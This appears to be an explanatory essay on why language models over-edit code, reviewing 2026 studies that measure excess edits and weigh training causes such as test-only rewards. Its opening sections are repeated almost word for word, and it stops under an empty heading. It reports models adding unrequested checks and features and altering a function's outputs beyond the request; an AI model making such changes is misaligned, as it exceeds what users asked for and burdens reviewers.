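# Why language models rewrite more code than an edit request requires

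## What is over-editing, and where in training could it come from?

Over-editing is the tendency of language models to change more code than a request requires, even when the resulting program still works. Programmers use these models heavily, and much of their work is changing code that other people wrote and still depend on. Reviewers have to read every changed line, so a needlessly large change takes longer to review even when it is correct, and it can alter behaviour that the tests never check. Most of the careful measurements date from 2026, and the explanations for over-editing are less settled than the measurements.

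*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an example using a Python function from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with reference solutions and tests. The function contains an off-by-one error, meaning that a boundary in the code is one step away from where it should be. The smallest repair changes one line. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code to check the inputs, convert number types, screen out missing values and resample a curve. Both repairs pass the same five tests, so the tests required none of the additions. Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 leading models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the typical repair ranged from 2 inserted lines to 60.

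### What counts as over-editing

A diff, or patch, is the set of lines added, removed or altered between the old code and the new. The minimal fix is the smallest change that satisfies the request. A model over-edits when it produces working code but changes more than the minimal fix does.

For most real code, nobody knows the minimal fix with certainty. To get a known fix, Zhu and colleagues took 400 BigCodeBench problems and introduced one or two small errors into each reference solution, such as changing `<` to `<=` or `range(n)` to `range(n+1)`. They kept only the versions that failed the original tests. Undoing the change then serves as the minimal fix. In half of the tasks this takes a single token (a keyword, name, operator or punctuation mark), and it never touches more than two lines. This fix isn't always the smallest possible, because one model they later trained found smaller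 repairs in about a fifth of its successes on unfamiliar kinds of bug.

A real bug in a large codebase has no known minimal fix to compare a patch against, and "minimal" can mean several things. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) distinguish three definitions. The first is the passing patch with the fewest blocks of changed lines, but finding it would take an infeasible search. The second is the smallest change in behaviour that meets a formal specification, but few projects have one. They chose a third, weaker definition that they could check, under which a patch is minimal if removing any single block makes the tests fail. This check takes little computation, but it depends on how thorough the tests are, and it misses unnecessary blocks that can only be removed together.

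Over-edited code can still work, so over-editing is a different fault from a wrong fix, but the two often occur together. In *PAFT*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a bug in a single control token. The model rewrote the condition, moved a statement into a branch and altered a nearby comment, and the extra changes made the patch fail its tests. Zhu and colleagues measure edit size only on repairs that pass, so their over-editing figures would exclude a patch like that. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct. Chai and colleagues (2026) estimate that 1.85% of the verdicts in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, a test set built from planted bugs, are false positives, where a patch passes the tests but is still wrong.

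A refactoring that the user asked for isn't over-editing, however many lines it touches. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, so a broad rewrite is what the user requested. Zhu and colleagues exclude such requests, along with new features and code written from scratch, because no small reference change exists to compare against. Their results therefore describe only local repairs.

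A big patch also doesn't prove over-editing by itself. Goel and colleagues examined patches from coding agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python issues, 61% of the edits beyond the needed code went into test files, where many reviewers would welcome them.

### Measuring the excess

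Counting lines is crude, since one altered character marks a whole line as changed. Zhu and colleagues count tokens. They strip out comments and formatting, then find the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version of a function into the other (the Levenshtein distance). They divide by the token count of the longer version, which gives a number d between 0 and 1. The excess edit distance is

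excess = d(model output, buggy code) − d(minimal fix, buggy code)

Suppose a function of 100 tokens has one wrong token. The minimal fix replaces that token, so its distance is 1/100, or 0.01. If the model instead replaces 20 tokens, including the wrong one, and adds 20 more, it makes 40 edits. The longer of the two versions has 120 tokens, so the distance is 40/120, or about 0.33, and the excess is about 0.32. A model that made only the minimal fix would score zero, and one that found a smaller repair would score slightly below zero.

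Because the score is divided by length, the same number of edits scores lower in a longer function. The same 40 edits in a 400-token function would give 40/420 minus 1/400, or about 0.09, although the reviewer has just as many new tokens to read. The BigCodeBench functions average only about ten executable lines, so even a small rewrite can score high. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of changed lines by the length of the buggy program and subtracts nothing, so a score of 0.3 on its scale represents a different amount of rewriting than 0.3 on this one.

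Excess distance largely matches developers' preferences between patches. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs and asked which repair in each pair was easier to review. When a majority agreed, the patch they chose had the lower excess distance 94.8% of the time. The measure is less reliable for judging a single patch. In a separate audit of 100 working repairs with high excess distance, one annotator judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were legitimate alternative fixes that happened to be larger, and 4 were unclear.

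### Why look at training at all

Over-editing may have a simpler cause than training. An agent looking for a bug may add print statements and trial changes, then leave them in the code. If this were the only cause, a clean-up step at the end would solve the problem.

Goel and colleagues tested whether surplus code is left over from exploring and debugging. They replayed thousands of agent sessions and traced every block of the final patch to the step that last wrote it. Of 3,987 blocks of code that the tests did not need, only 154 (3.9%) came from exploring or debugging, while 83% came from steps in which the agent was constructing the fix. The researchers had preregistered that they would look for causes in training if the share from exploring and debugging was under 15%. The code-only share meets that condition, but the share over all blocks, including test files, was 25.7%, and they added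 the code-only figure after a pilot study. Their method also credits a block to the fix if the agent revised it while constructing the fix, even if the block began as an experiment. I don't think either point is large enough to rescue the leftover theory for code, and the model seems to write the surplus as part of its solution.

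## What is over-editing, and where in training could it come from?

Over-editing is the tendency of language models to make a larger change to an existing program than the user asked for, while still producing working code. Programmers often ask these models to change code that other people wrote and still depend on. Reviewers have to read every changed line, so a needlessly large change takes longer to review even when it is correct, and it can alter behaviour that the tests don't check. Most of the careful measurements date from 2026, and the explanations for over-editing are less settled.

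*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a Python function with an off-by-one error, meaning a boundary in the code is one step away from where it should be. The function comes from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with reference solutions and tests. Changing one line fixes the error, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new lines check the inputs, convert number types, screen out missing values and resample a curve. Both fixes pass the same five tests, so the tests required none of these additions. Zhu and colleagues also gave the same input to 20 leading models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

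### What counts as over-editing

A diff, or patch, is the set of lines that differ between the old code and the new. The minimal fix is the smallest change that satisfies the request. Over-editing means changing more than the minimal fix does while still producing code that works.

For most real code, nobody knows the minimal fix with certainty, so Zhu and colleagues broke working code themselves. They took 400 BigCodeBench problems and made one or two small changes to each reference solution, such as turning `<` into `<=` or `range(n)` into `range(n+1)`. They kept only the broken versions that failed the original tests. Undoing the changes then serves as the minimal fix. It involves a single token (a keyword, name, operator or punctuation mark) in half of the tasks and never touches more than two lines. It is not always the smallest possible fix, because one model they later trained found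 smaller repairs in about a fifth of its successes on unfamiliar kinds of bug.

A real bug in a large codebase has no minimal fix known in advance. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) distinguish three meanings of "minimal". The first is the patch with the fewest blocks of changed lines among all patches that pass, but finding it would take an infeasible search. The second is the smallest change in behaviour that meets a formal specification, but few projects have one. They used the third, a weaker definition that they could check, under which a patch is minimal if removing any single block makes the tests fail. This check depends on how thorough the tests are, and it misses surplus blocks that can only be removed together.

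Over-editing is a criticism of code that works, so it differs from a wrong fix, but the two can occur together. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in a single control token. The model rewrote the condition, moved a statement into a branch and altered a nearby comment, and the extra changes made the patch fail its tests. Zhu and colleagues measure edit size only on repairs that pass, so they would count a patch like that as a failure and leave it out of their over-editing figures. Patches that pass can also be wrong. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai and colleagues, 2026), which also plants bugs in working programs, reports a 1.85% rate of false positives (patches that pass the tests but are still wrong).

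Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, isn't over-editing when the user asks for it, however many lines change. Zhu and colleagues exclude such requests, along with new features and code written from scratch, so their results describe only local repairs.

A large patch does not by itself prove that a model over-edited. Goel and colleagues examined patches from coding agents, models that work through a task in many steps by reading files, running commands and editing. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python tasks, 61% of the edits beyond the needed code were in test files, and a reviewer may well welcome those edits.

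### Measuring the excess

Counting lines is crude, since one altered character marks a whole line as changed. Zhu and colleagues count tokens. They strip out comments and formatting, then find the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version of a function into the other (the Levenshtein distance). They divide by the token count of the longer version, which gives a number d between 0 and 1. The excess edit distance is

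excess = d(model output, buggy code) − d(minimal fix, buggy code)

Suppose a 100-token function has one wrong token. The minimal fix substitutes that token, so its distance is 1/100, or 0.01. If a model instead replaces 20 tokens, including the wrong one, and adds 20 more, it makes 40 edits. The longer version now has 120 tokens, so the distance is 40/120, or about 0.33, and the excess is about 0.32. A model that made only the minimal fix would have an excess of zero, and one that found an even smaller repair would have an excess slightly below zero.

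Dividing by function length affects how scores compare. The same 40 edits in a 400-token function would give 40/420 minus 1/400, or about 0.09, although the reviewer has just as many new tokens to read. The BigCodeBench functions are short, about ten executable lines on average, so even a modest rewrite produces a high score. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts changed lines, divides by the length of the buggy program and subtracts nothing, so a score of 0.3 on its scale does not mean the same amount of rewriting as 0.3 on this one.

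Zhu and colleagues tested whether excess distance matches programmers' judgments by showing three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs and asking which repair in each pair was easier to review. When a majority of the developers agreed, the patch they chose had the lower excess distance 94.8% of the time. Excess distance is less reliable for judging a single patch. In a separate audit of 100 working repairs with high excess, one annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, while 17 were legitimate alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

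### Why look at training at all

A simpler explanation to consider before blaming training is that an agent may add print statements and trial changes while hunting for a bug, then leave them in. If that were the only cause, a clean-up step at the end would solve the problem.

Goel and colleagues tested this by replaying 6,728 successful agent sessions and tracing every block of the final patch to the step that last wrote it. Of 3,987 blocks of code that the tests did not need, only 154 came from steps in which the agent was exploring or debugging. The agents wrote 83% of them while constructing the fix. The researchers had preregistered that they would look for causes in training if the share from exploring or debugging was under 15%. That share was 3.9% for code but 25.7% for all blocks, including test files, and they added the code-only figure after a pilot study. Their method also credits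 a block to the fix if the agent revised it there, even when the block began as an experiment. Neither point looks large enough to make leftovers from exploring or debugging the main source of the unneeded code. Since agents write most of that code as part of the solution, the model's training is a natural place to look for the cause.

### Four stages of training

A coding model typically goes through four kinds of training, and each could shape how it edits.

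In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. A proposed cause of over-editing is that this material consists mostly of whole files and finished functions, so the model gets far more practice writing code in full than changing one line of it.

Next, in instruction tuning, developers train the model to imitate good answers to example requests. If most of those answers are complete, tidy programs, the model may learn to respond with a complete, tidy program even when the user asks for a small repair.

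In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two answers, and training pushes the model towards the preferred answers. Raters may favour visible improvements, such as added checks and clearer names, over a small fix that looks like it took no effort.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tests. The model writes several attempts at a task, a program runs the tests on each, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. This may contribute to over-editing because a reward that counts only passing tests is the same for a one-line repair and a sixty-line rewrite if both pass.

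Two other possible causes lie outside training. The first is an ambiguous request. "Fix my function" doesn't specify how much to change, so a model may change more than the person wants. Zhu and colleagues favour a similar explanation. They call over-editing a "task-framing mismatch", in which the model behaves as though its job were to deliver robust code. The second is the harness, the program that gives the model files and tools and applies its edits. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) contrasts two formats that a harness can require, a diff or the entire file written out again. Writing out the entire file gives the model a chance to alter any line.

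More than one of these explanations could be true. Each stage of training starts from the model the previous stage produced, so later stages could preserve or strengthen a habit from pretraining. We can't tell which happened by looking at the finished model.

### Four grades of evidence

For each cause, the sections that follow use the same scale, from strongest to weakest:

- **(a)** Researchers changed the suspected factor under controlled conditions and measured over-editing before and after.
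- **(b)** Researchers changed something close to the suspected factor.
- **(c)** Models that differ in the factor also differ in over-editing.
- **(d)** The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

Work on test-based rewards offers an example of grade (a). *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on a reward that counted only passing tests, and tracked the size of its edits throughout. Once the pass rate levelled off, the average edit on the training tasks grew from about four lines to about eight. This controlled experiment had mixed results, though. On tasks the model hadn't seen, it edited slightly fewer lines than before training, but a smaller share of those lines was necessary for the repair.

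Grade (b) covers experiments that don't test the exact factor or don't measure the exact outcome. For instance, adding examples of real edits after pretraining is close to changing the pretraining material, but not the same. *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* (2025) reports that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on GitHub commits, the recorded changes to public projects, brought limited improvement in code editing. It measured general editing skill, so its result is only weak evidence about the size of edits. Tests of remedies also belong in this grade. Zhu and colleagues made models edit less by training them with a reward that penalized large changes. This shows that training can reduce over-editing, but not that the lack of such a penalty caused it.

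Comparisons between models, grade (c), are easy to run but also easy to misread. Goel and colleagues found that three of Google's Gemini Flash models left more unneeded code than human developers did, while 11 of the 18 models they tested left less. The models differ in data, size, rewards and much else at once, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. Much of the informal discussion of over-editing, and some of the published discussion, is grade (d). Chai and colleagues, for example, suggest that models fall back on generating code from scratch because that is what they do best. This explanation fits the patches in their benchmark, but they didn't test it by changing a model's training.

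Experiments of grade (a) are rare for frontier models, the most capable systems on the market, mainly because the companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their training data or the full details of their rewards, or release the weights. To test whether whole-file data causes over-editing, a researcher would need to know what the data was, train a second model on a different mixture with everything else held fixed, and compare the two. Outsiders can send a request and read the reply. Zhu and colleagues used the closed models through paid interfaces of this kind and did all of their training on Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. Zhan and colleagues put GPT-5.6 Sol among the "models we cannot train", and the largest model they did train has 27 billion parameters.

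The two causes outside training are the wording of the request and the harness. Anyone can test them, even on closed models, by changing only one and measuring the difference. Pretraining is the hardest to test, because open weights seldom come with the training data and most university groups can't afford to repeat a large pretraining run. Outsiders can test the later stages of training on a small open model, but they must then argue that the result carries over to a much larger one whose data and rewards they have never seen.

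## How much do models over-edit, and what must an explanation account for?

How much models over-edit depends on where the bug comes from. When researchers plant a bug in a short function, most leading models change far more than the repair requires. When agents fix real issues in large codebases, their patches are about twice as long as the developers', but most of the extra edits are tests and documentation. By one common check, the agents' code contains slightly less surplus code than the developers'. An explanation of over-editing must account for both results.

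### Planted bugs in short functions

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 model settings on their 400 planted-bug tasks. Each setting was one model with its reasoning mode (writing out intermediate thinking before the answer) either on or off. They told every model to leave the function's signature, default arguments and docstring alone. The plain request ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The word "complete" may itself invite additions, so these figures may not hold for other phrasings.

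Across the 50 settings, the mean excess edit distance was 0.195. The typical function in the set has about 100 tokens and needs one or two of them changed, so the average working repair altered roughly 20 tokens too many. The settings differed a great deal, as this selection shows:

| Model setting | Repairs that pass the tests | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 91.2% | 0.060 |
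| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 |
| GLM 5 | 84.0% | 0.097 |
| Mistral Medium | 80.2% | 0.132 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reasoning | 85.8% | 0.145 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 72.3% | 0.395 |
| GPT-5 High | 71.3% | 0.438 |

A model's skill at fixing bugs doesn't determine how much it rewrites. Mistral Medium and GPT-5.5 repair almost the same share of the functions, but GPT-5.5's excess is more than twice as large. At the extremes of the table, the most accurate models also edit the least, so larger rewrites did not bring extra correctness there.

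Which company made a model is a better predictor of its excess. All eight settings of OpenAI models have an excess between 0.299 and 0.438, and only one setting from any other company, a Qwen3 model from Alibaba, reaches that range. The excess of Anthropic's models fell over time. With reasoning off, it went from 0.278 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.151 for Sonnet 4 and 0.101 for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's models show no such trend, since GPT-4.1 scored 0.310 and the much later GPT-5.5 scored 0.299.

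Zhu and colleagues also measured cognitive complexity, a score that rises with each branch in the code and rises more when branches are nested. On average, GPT-5 High's repairs scored 3.8 points higher than the correct repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7's scored less than 0.1 higher. Fixing a planted bug of this kind requires no new branches, so nearly all of that increase is extra logic for a reviewer to follow.

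Reasoning has mixed effects. Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of models with and without reasoning on tasks that both versions had solved. With the plain request, reasoning slightly lowered the excess for most pairs, but Claude Opus 4.7 did marginally worse with it. GPT-5.5's edits were about the same size with reasoning but noticeably more complex. Increasing model size doesn't eliminate over-editing either. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder family, which runs from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models fixed more bugs, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The figures for the smallest models mean little because they come from the few bugs those models fixed.

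### What the extra code does

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 design categories for what models add. They fixed the definitions, then had the same model label all 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, allowing several labels per repair. The repairs came from five leading models working on a larger set of 2,000 corrupted functions.

The two most common categories were adding broad validation, checks or fallbacks (64.2% of the repairs) and rewriting the flow of data through the function, in effect solving the task again (63.2%). In one repair with added checks, the bug was in a guard on numeric data, but GPT-5.5 also added JSON parsing, handling for strings and lists, and new plot labels. In one with rewritten data flow, DeepSeek V3.2 had to correct an empty-input check in a function that counts fruit, but it replaced the counting code with its own dictionaries and loops.

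A further 34.7% of the repairs changed the function's return value or side effects. While repairing a function that logged processor measurements as one record per line, GPT-5.5 made it write a single JSON array instead. The tests passed, but any program that reads that log line by line would probably fail. Another 23.6% added features nobody had requested, such as plot legends and grids, and 3.2% added backup data such as a hard-coded word list.

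These percentages describe the worst repairs, about 6% of the 8,195 that worked. In nearly a third of the working repairs, the model changed no more than the minimal fix did, and these repairs almost never received a label. Among repairs with a small excess (up to 0.1), 13.8% contained defensive additions and only 2.4% contained the other main category, a rewritten data flow. A model can add one check to an otherwise small repair, but solving the task again almost always produces a large edit.

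GPT-5.5 labelled its own repairs, which may have biased the labels. When five models labelled a sample of 500 repairs, they agreed well on most categories but only moderately on whether a repair had changed the function's outputs. GPT-5.5 also wrote 213 of the 530 large repairs. Without those, the share with defensive additions falls to 53.0% and the share with rewritten data flow rises to 69.7%. This implies that about four in five of GPT-5.5's large repairs contained defensive additions. So even among models that over-edit heavily, the kind of unnecessary change varies.

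A high excess usually indicates unnecessary edits. In the audit described earlier, 82.3% of the repairs with a clear verdict contained them, though because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be between about 74% and 89%.

Models rewrite more code for some types of bug than for others. Errors in slice bounds (the start and end positions used to cut a piece out of a list) led to an average excess of 0.353, the highest of any type, although models fixed 87.4% of them. This average may rest on few functions, since only three of the 400 benchmark tasks contain such an error, though the comparison of bug types uses the larger set of 2,000. List-indexing errors, at 0.244, and wrong comparison operators, at 0.210, are more common and show the same tendency. Inverted conditions led models to add the most complexity.

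Zhu and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is the cause, because a single wrong index can look like a sign that the whole function handles its inputs carelessly. The high success rate on slice errors fits their view that difficulty isn't the cause. They didn't test their suggestion, for example by telling a model that the rest of the function was sound.

### Several bugs in one program

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* also finds that models differ widely, using a different measure. Chai and colleagues had language models plant single-line bugs in solutions to BigCodeBench problems and to competition problems from LiveCodeBench. The resulting 5,751 programs each contain up to four bugs, spaced at least three lines apart.

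They score each answer on recall and precision. Recall is the share of the bugs that the model fixed. To check one bug, they take a version of the program with all the other bugs correctly repaired, insert only the model's edit for this one, and run the tests. Precision is the share of the model's edited lines that were necessary for its successful fixes. If a model fixes two bugs with one line each but edits ten lines in total, and the program has no other bugs, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. Because a sensible repair can take more lines than the reference fix, they give credit for up to two extra lines per bug if the fix needs them.

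Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 75.7% of the programs, with a precision of 71.8%. GPT-5.1-Codex passed on nearly the same share, 76.1%, but its precision was 39.7%. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 79.0%, and a precision of 45.0%. All nine models had instructions to make minimal edits, and precision dropped sharply for every model that Chai and colleagues also ran without them.

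The ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. Chai and colleagues first removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models had handled perfectly, and the models' precision would be higher with those programs included. The models still differed widely on a harder set of 484 programs with bugs up to several lines long, about half of them taken from real repositories. On that set, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 77.8% precision. GPT-5.5 passed the tests about as often as Gemini, but its precision was 60.9%.

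On 500 of the programs, Chai and colleagues let models revise failed answers up to three times, in one version showing them the tests and error messages. The models fixed more bugs, but their precision mostly stayed level or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest precision of the agent set-ups, at only about 50%.

Recall of memorised public solutions is unlikely to be the main cause of over-editing. Chai and colleagues tested this by having a model rewrite the correct solutions in different words before planting the bugs. A model reciting the original solution should then have changed more lines, lowering its precision. Instead, precision rose slightly, from 73.0% to between 75.8% and 76.5%. A general habit of writing complete solutions could still contribute, since rewording the solutions would not necessarily remove it.

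The researchers also read a sample of answers that passed the tests with imperfect precision. Of the edits, 66.8% altered blocks that were already correct, 9.8% added redundant checks, and 7.8% regenerated the whole solution. Defensive checks make up a much smaller part of the unnecessary edits here than in Zhu and colleagues' large repairs, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because one gives each repair as many labels as apply and the other assigns each edit a single type. The models in this benchmark were also told to edit minimally, which may have discouraged the more conspicuous additions.

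### Patch size in real codebases

Planted bugs have a known minimal fix, but a one-token error in a ten-line function is very different from most maintenance work. For real issues, the obvious comparison is the patch the project's developers wrote.

In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared patches from 28 repair systems on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developers' patches, using only the issues each system had resolved. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did. At the median, the systems changed 121.78% more lines, counting both insertions and deletions, and the net growth in code was 80.91% larger. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a program, was 43.99% higher.

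These numbers are high partly because agents often leave new tests or scripts that reproduce the bug in their patches, and every line of those files counts. Luo and colleagues checked for such files by hand. The four systems whose patches were more than ten times the size of the developers' were all among the five that left these files most often. Five different models ran in SWE-agent, an open research harness, and their patches were 276% to 4,462% larger than the developers'. Ranking these five by patch size gives the same order as ranking them by the number of resolved issues with test or reproduction files in the patch. Five systems left no such files in any patch, but still changed 18% to 98% more lines than developers.

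The other feature is that Luo and colleagues divide the size of each patch by the size of the developer's patch and then average the ratios, which gives tiny fixes great weight. Suppose a developer fixes one issue with 1 line and another with 100, and an agent uses 4 lines and 80. The ratios are 4 and 0.8, so the average is 2.4 and the agent appears to write 140% more. In total it changed 84 lines against the developer's 101, which is 17% fewer. Both numbers are correct, but the average describes the typical small fix, where over-editing is most visible, and the total describes how much code there is to review.

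### Which blocks does the patch need?

Goel and colleagues measured which parts of a patch the tests require, as well as its size. They collected 7,660 successful sessions from 18 models working in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 were on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. For each final patch, they undid one block of adjoining changed lines at a time and reran the task's tests. A patch's necessity precision is the share of its blocks whose removal makes the tests fail.

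The paper illustrates necessity precision with an invented bug. The function parse_date should return None when it receives an empty string, but it raises an error. An agent submits a patch with four blocks: a check on the input's type, the actual fix, a renamed local variable and a line that writes a debugging message. Undoing the fix makes the test fail, but the test still passes if any one of the other blocks is undone. Only one of the four blocks is necessary, so the patch's necessity precision is 0.25.

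Agents' patches looked bloated by size, as Luo and colleagues had found. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. But this ratio compares the agents' full patches, including tests, with only the developers' source code, because SWE-bench stores the developers' tests separately. Without test files, the ratio is 1.09. For blocks of program code alone it is 0.86, so by this count the median model changes slightly less code than the developers.

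Goel and colleagues sorted the extra edits, which they counted as all changes to test files plus any other block not needed to pass the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were in test files, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and 5% were comments or formatting. The added tests do some good. When the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, while the projects' existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. On DeepSWE, where most tasks ask for a new feature, code makes up 58% of the extra edits.

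For code blocks alone, mean necessity precision on SWE-bench Verified was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unnecessary for passing the tests. On DeepSWE, agents averaged 0.797 and developers 0.785, a negligible difference.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.6 Flash, three releases of Google's smaller and faster line, did worse. They scored 0.765, 0.789 and 0.791 on SWE-bench Verified, 7 to 10 points below the developers on the same tasks. Ability again explains little. Claude Sonnet 5 resolved 80.6% of the benchmark's issues and Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved 81.4%, but Gemini's patches contained 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet's. Goel and colleagues checked whether the Flash models scored lower only because they had solved different issues, but the three still did significantly worse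 than the developers on the 99 fully graded issues that all 18 models resolved.

Necessity precision catches unneeded changes that are separate from the fix but misses those mixed into it, which Zhu and colleagues call data-flow rewriting. This matters when comparing it with the function-level results. If a model rewrites a whole function to correct one line, the changed lines are adjacent and form a single block. Undoing that block brings back the bug and the tests fail, so the whole rewrite counts as needed. The method also gives a perfect score to any patch with only one code block, which includes half of the developers' patches. When Goel and colleagues left out single-block patches, developers averaged 0.729 and agents about 0.75.

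The blind spot probably hides less surplus than the function-level studies would suggest. Large hidden rewrites would raise the count of changed code lines, and that count was no higher for agents than for developers. However, a rewrite can replace existing lines without adding many, and a line count no higher than the developers' doesn't rule out waste in patches that should have been smaller than theirs.

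### Why a stricter check reverses the comparison

Tests can also miss behaviour that people want. Judged by the task tests alone, 434 of the developers' 1,317 code blocks were unneeded, though the developers presumably had good reasons for many of them. Goel and colleagues therefore added a second check for blocks that the tests did not require. They had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, write short scripts that call the changed code with various inputs and print the results. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developer's patch. If removing the block changed the output, and the developer's patch behaved like the full patch, they reclassified the block as needed.

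This raised the developers' mean from 0.864 to 0.970 and the agents' mean only to 0.925, so the agents went from 2.3 percentage points ahead to 4.5 behind.

Much of the reversal arises because Goel and colleagues' check compares every block with the developer's patch, even when the block comes from that patch. A developer's block therefore counts as needed whenever removing it changes a script's output, while an agent's block must also agree with what the developer did. If a developer adds an input check that nobody requested, it counts as needed, whereas an agent's equally optional but different input check counts as unneeded. Goel and colleagues' check reclassified 84% of the developers' doubtful blocks and 35% of the agents'.

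Goel and colleagues also tried a rule that treats agents and developers alike, counting a block as needed if removing it changes any behaviour. Under this rule, agents came out 0.8 points ahead. But the rule is too generous, because an unrequested change in behaviour is part of what people mean by over-editing. Neither rule settles whether agents or developers write less unneeded code. The safest conclusion is that these agents' patches contain roughly as much unneeded code as developers' patches, give or take a few points depending on the definition.

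The scripts are more useful for studying the agents' unneeded code than for comparing agents with developers. Of the 3,559 unneeded agent blocks that Goel and colleagues could examine this way, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for instance by raising or hiding an error on inputs close to the ones in the issue, so a reviewer can't dismiss them as clutter. For 1,586 of the 3,559 blocks (44.6%), the developer's version behaved like the patch without the block, so the agent had changed behaviour that the developer left alone.

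Goel and colleagues warn that SWE-bench Verified may be contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the issues and their fixes during training. A model that had seen the developer's fix would tend to write something close to it, which would make its patches look lean. The near-tie on DeepSWE, a newer set of original tasks, suggests that contamination isn't the whole reason agents compare so well. Goel and colleagues also cite a study in which project maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Nobody has yet asked human reviewers whether they would remove the blocks that this method marks as unneeded.

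### What a cause has to explain

In all three studies that compare individual models, models of similar ability over-edit by very different amounts. A cause they all share, such as learning from large quantities of finished code, could explain a common tendency to over-edit but couldn't by itself explain the differences between them. Something that varies between companies, and sometimes between releases from the same company, must strengthen or weaken that tendency.

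The three Gemini Flash models scored low across three consecutive releases, which suggests a lasting feature of how Google trains that line. The weakness doesn't appear to extend to all of Google's models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the most precise in Chai and colleagues' tests. OpenAI's results are less consistent. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested made some of the largest edits to short functions, while the later ones in Copilot CLI left no more unneeded code than developers did on SWE-bench Verified.

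That contrast is part of a wider disagreement between function-level and repository-level results, and the studies by Zhu and colleagues and Goel and colleagues have no models in common. The newer models may over-edit less. The studies also use different baselines, since a planted bug has a one- or two-line fix, while real developers' patches contain unnecessary changes themselves. Finally, the setting may change how a model behaves, because an agent in a large repository can see how much other code depends on what it edits, and a model given one isolated function can't. Testing the same models on both kinds of task would help separate these explanations.

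The most specific clue to the cause is what the extra code does. When models over-edit heavily, they mostly add protection against inputs not mentioned in the request, or they solve the whole task again in their own way. Both are reasonable when writing a new function. In agents' patches, too, the unneeded code usually changes behaviour, and little of it is left over from debugging. So a convincing explanation has to account for why a model given nearly correct code treats the job as writing a robust program, and why some models do this far more than others.

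## Do models learn it from whole files and finished functions?

Developers train code models mostly on finished code, so a model may write finished code whatever the user asks for. This would explain why most of the largest unnecessary edits solve the task again instead of patching it. Few studies have tested this idea directly. In the closest test, from 2023, models fresh from pretraining left the most unneeded code, and the same models left less after further training. There is better evidence for a narrower version of the idea, that each model changes code towards its own style, but the effect is modest and nobody has shown which stage of training produces it.

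### The argument step by step

Models may learn to write code in full during pretraining, because a typical training file holds only the current version of a program. If a developer once changed `<=` to `<` on line 140, the file contains only the `<`, so the model gets no practice at making the change. Instruction tuning may then strengthen the habit, if most examples pair a programming problem with a complete solution.

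When a user sends in a buggy function and describes what it should do, the request looks like a programming problem with a draft attached. A model in the habit of writing whole functions from descriptions would write a new one and use the user's code as a hint.

The function-level benchmarks use requests of this kind. Zhu and colleagues' prompt states the function's specification first, then introduces the faulty code as what the user has "written so far". *Precise Debugging Benchmark* also gave models the original task description along with the buggy program. An issue report in a large codebase rarely specifies a whole function, so the habit may be weaker there. That would fit Goel and colleagues' finding that agents' patches contained little unneeded code. Sending the same buggy functions without their descriptions would test this, but neither benchmark includes that condition. The claim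 that models treat a buggy function as a problem to solve again therefore describes many large edits well, but as a cause it is only grade (d).

### How often training data show an edit

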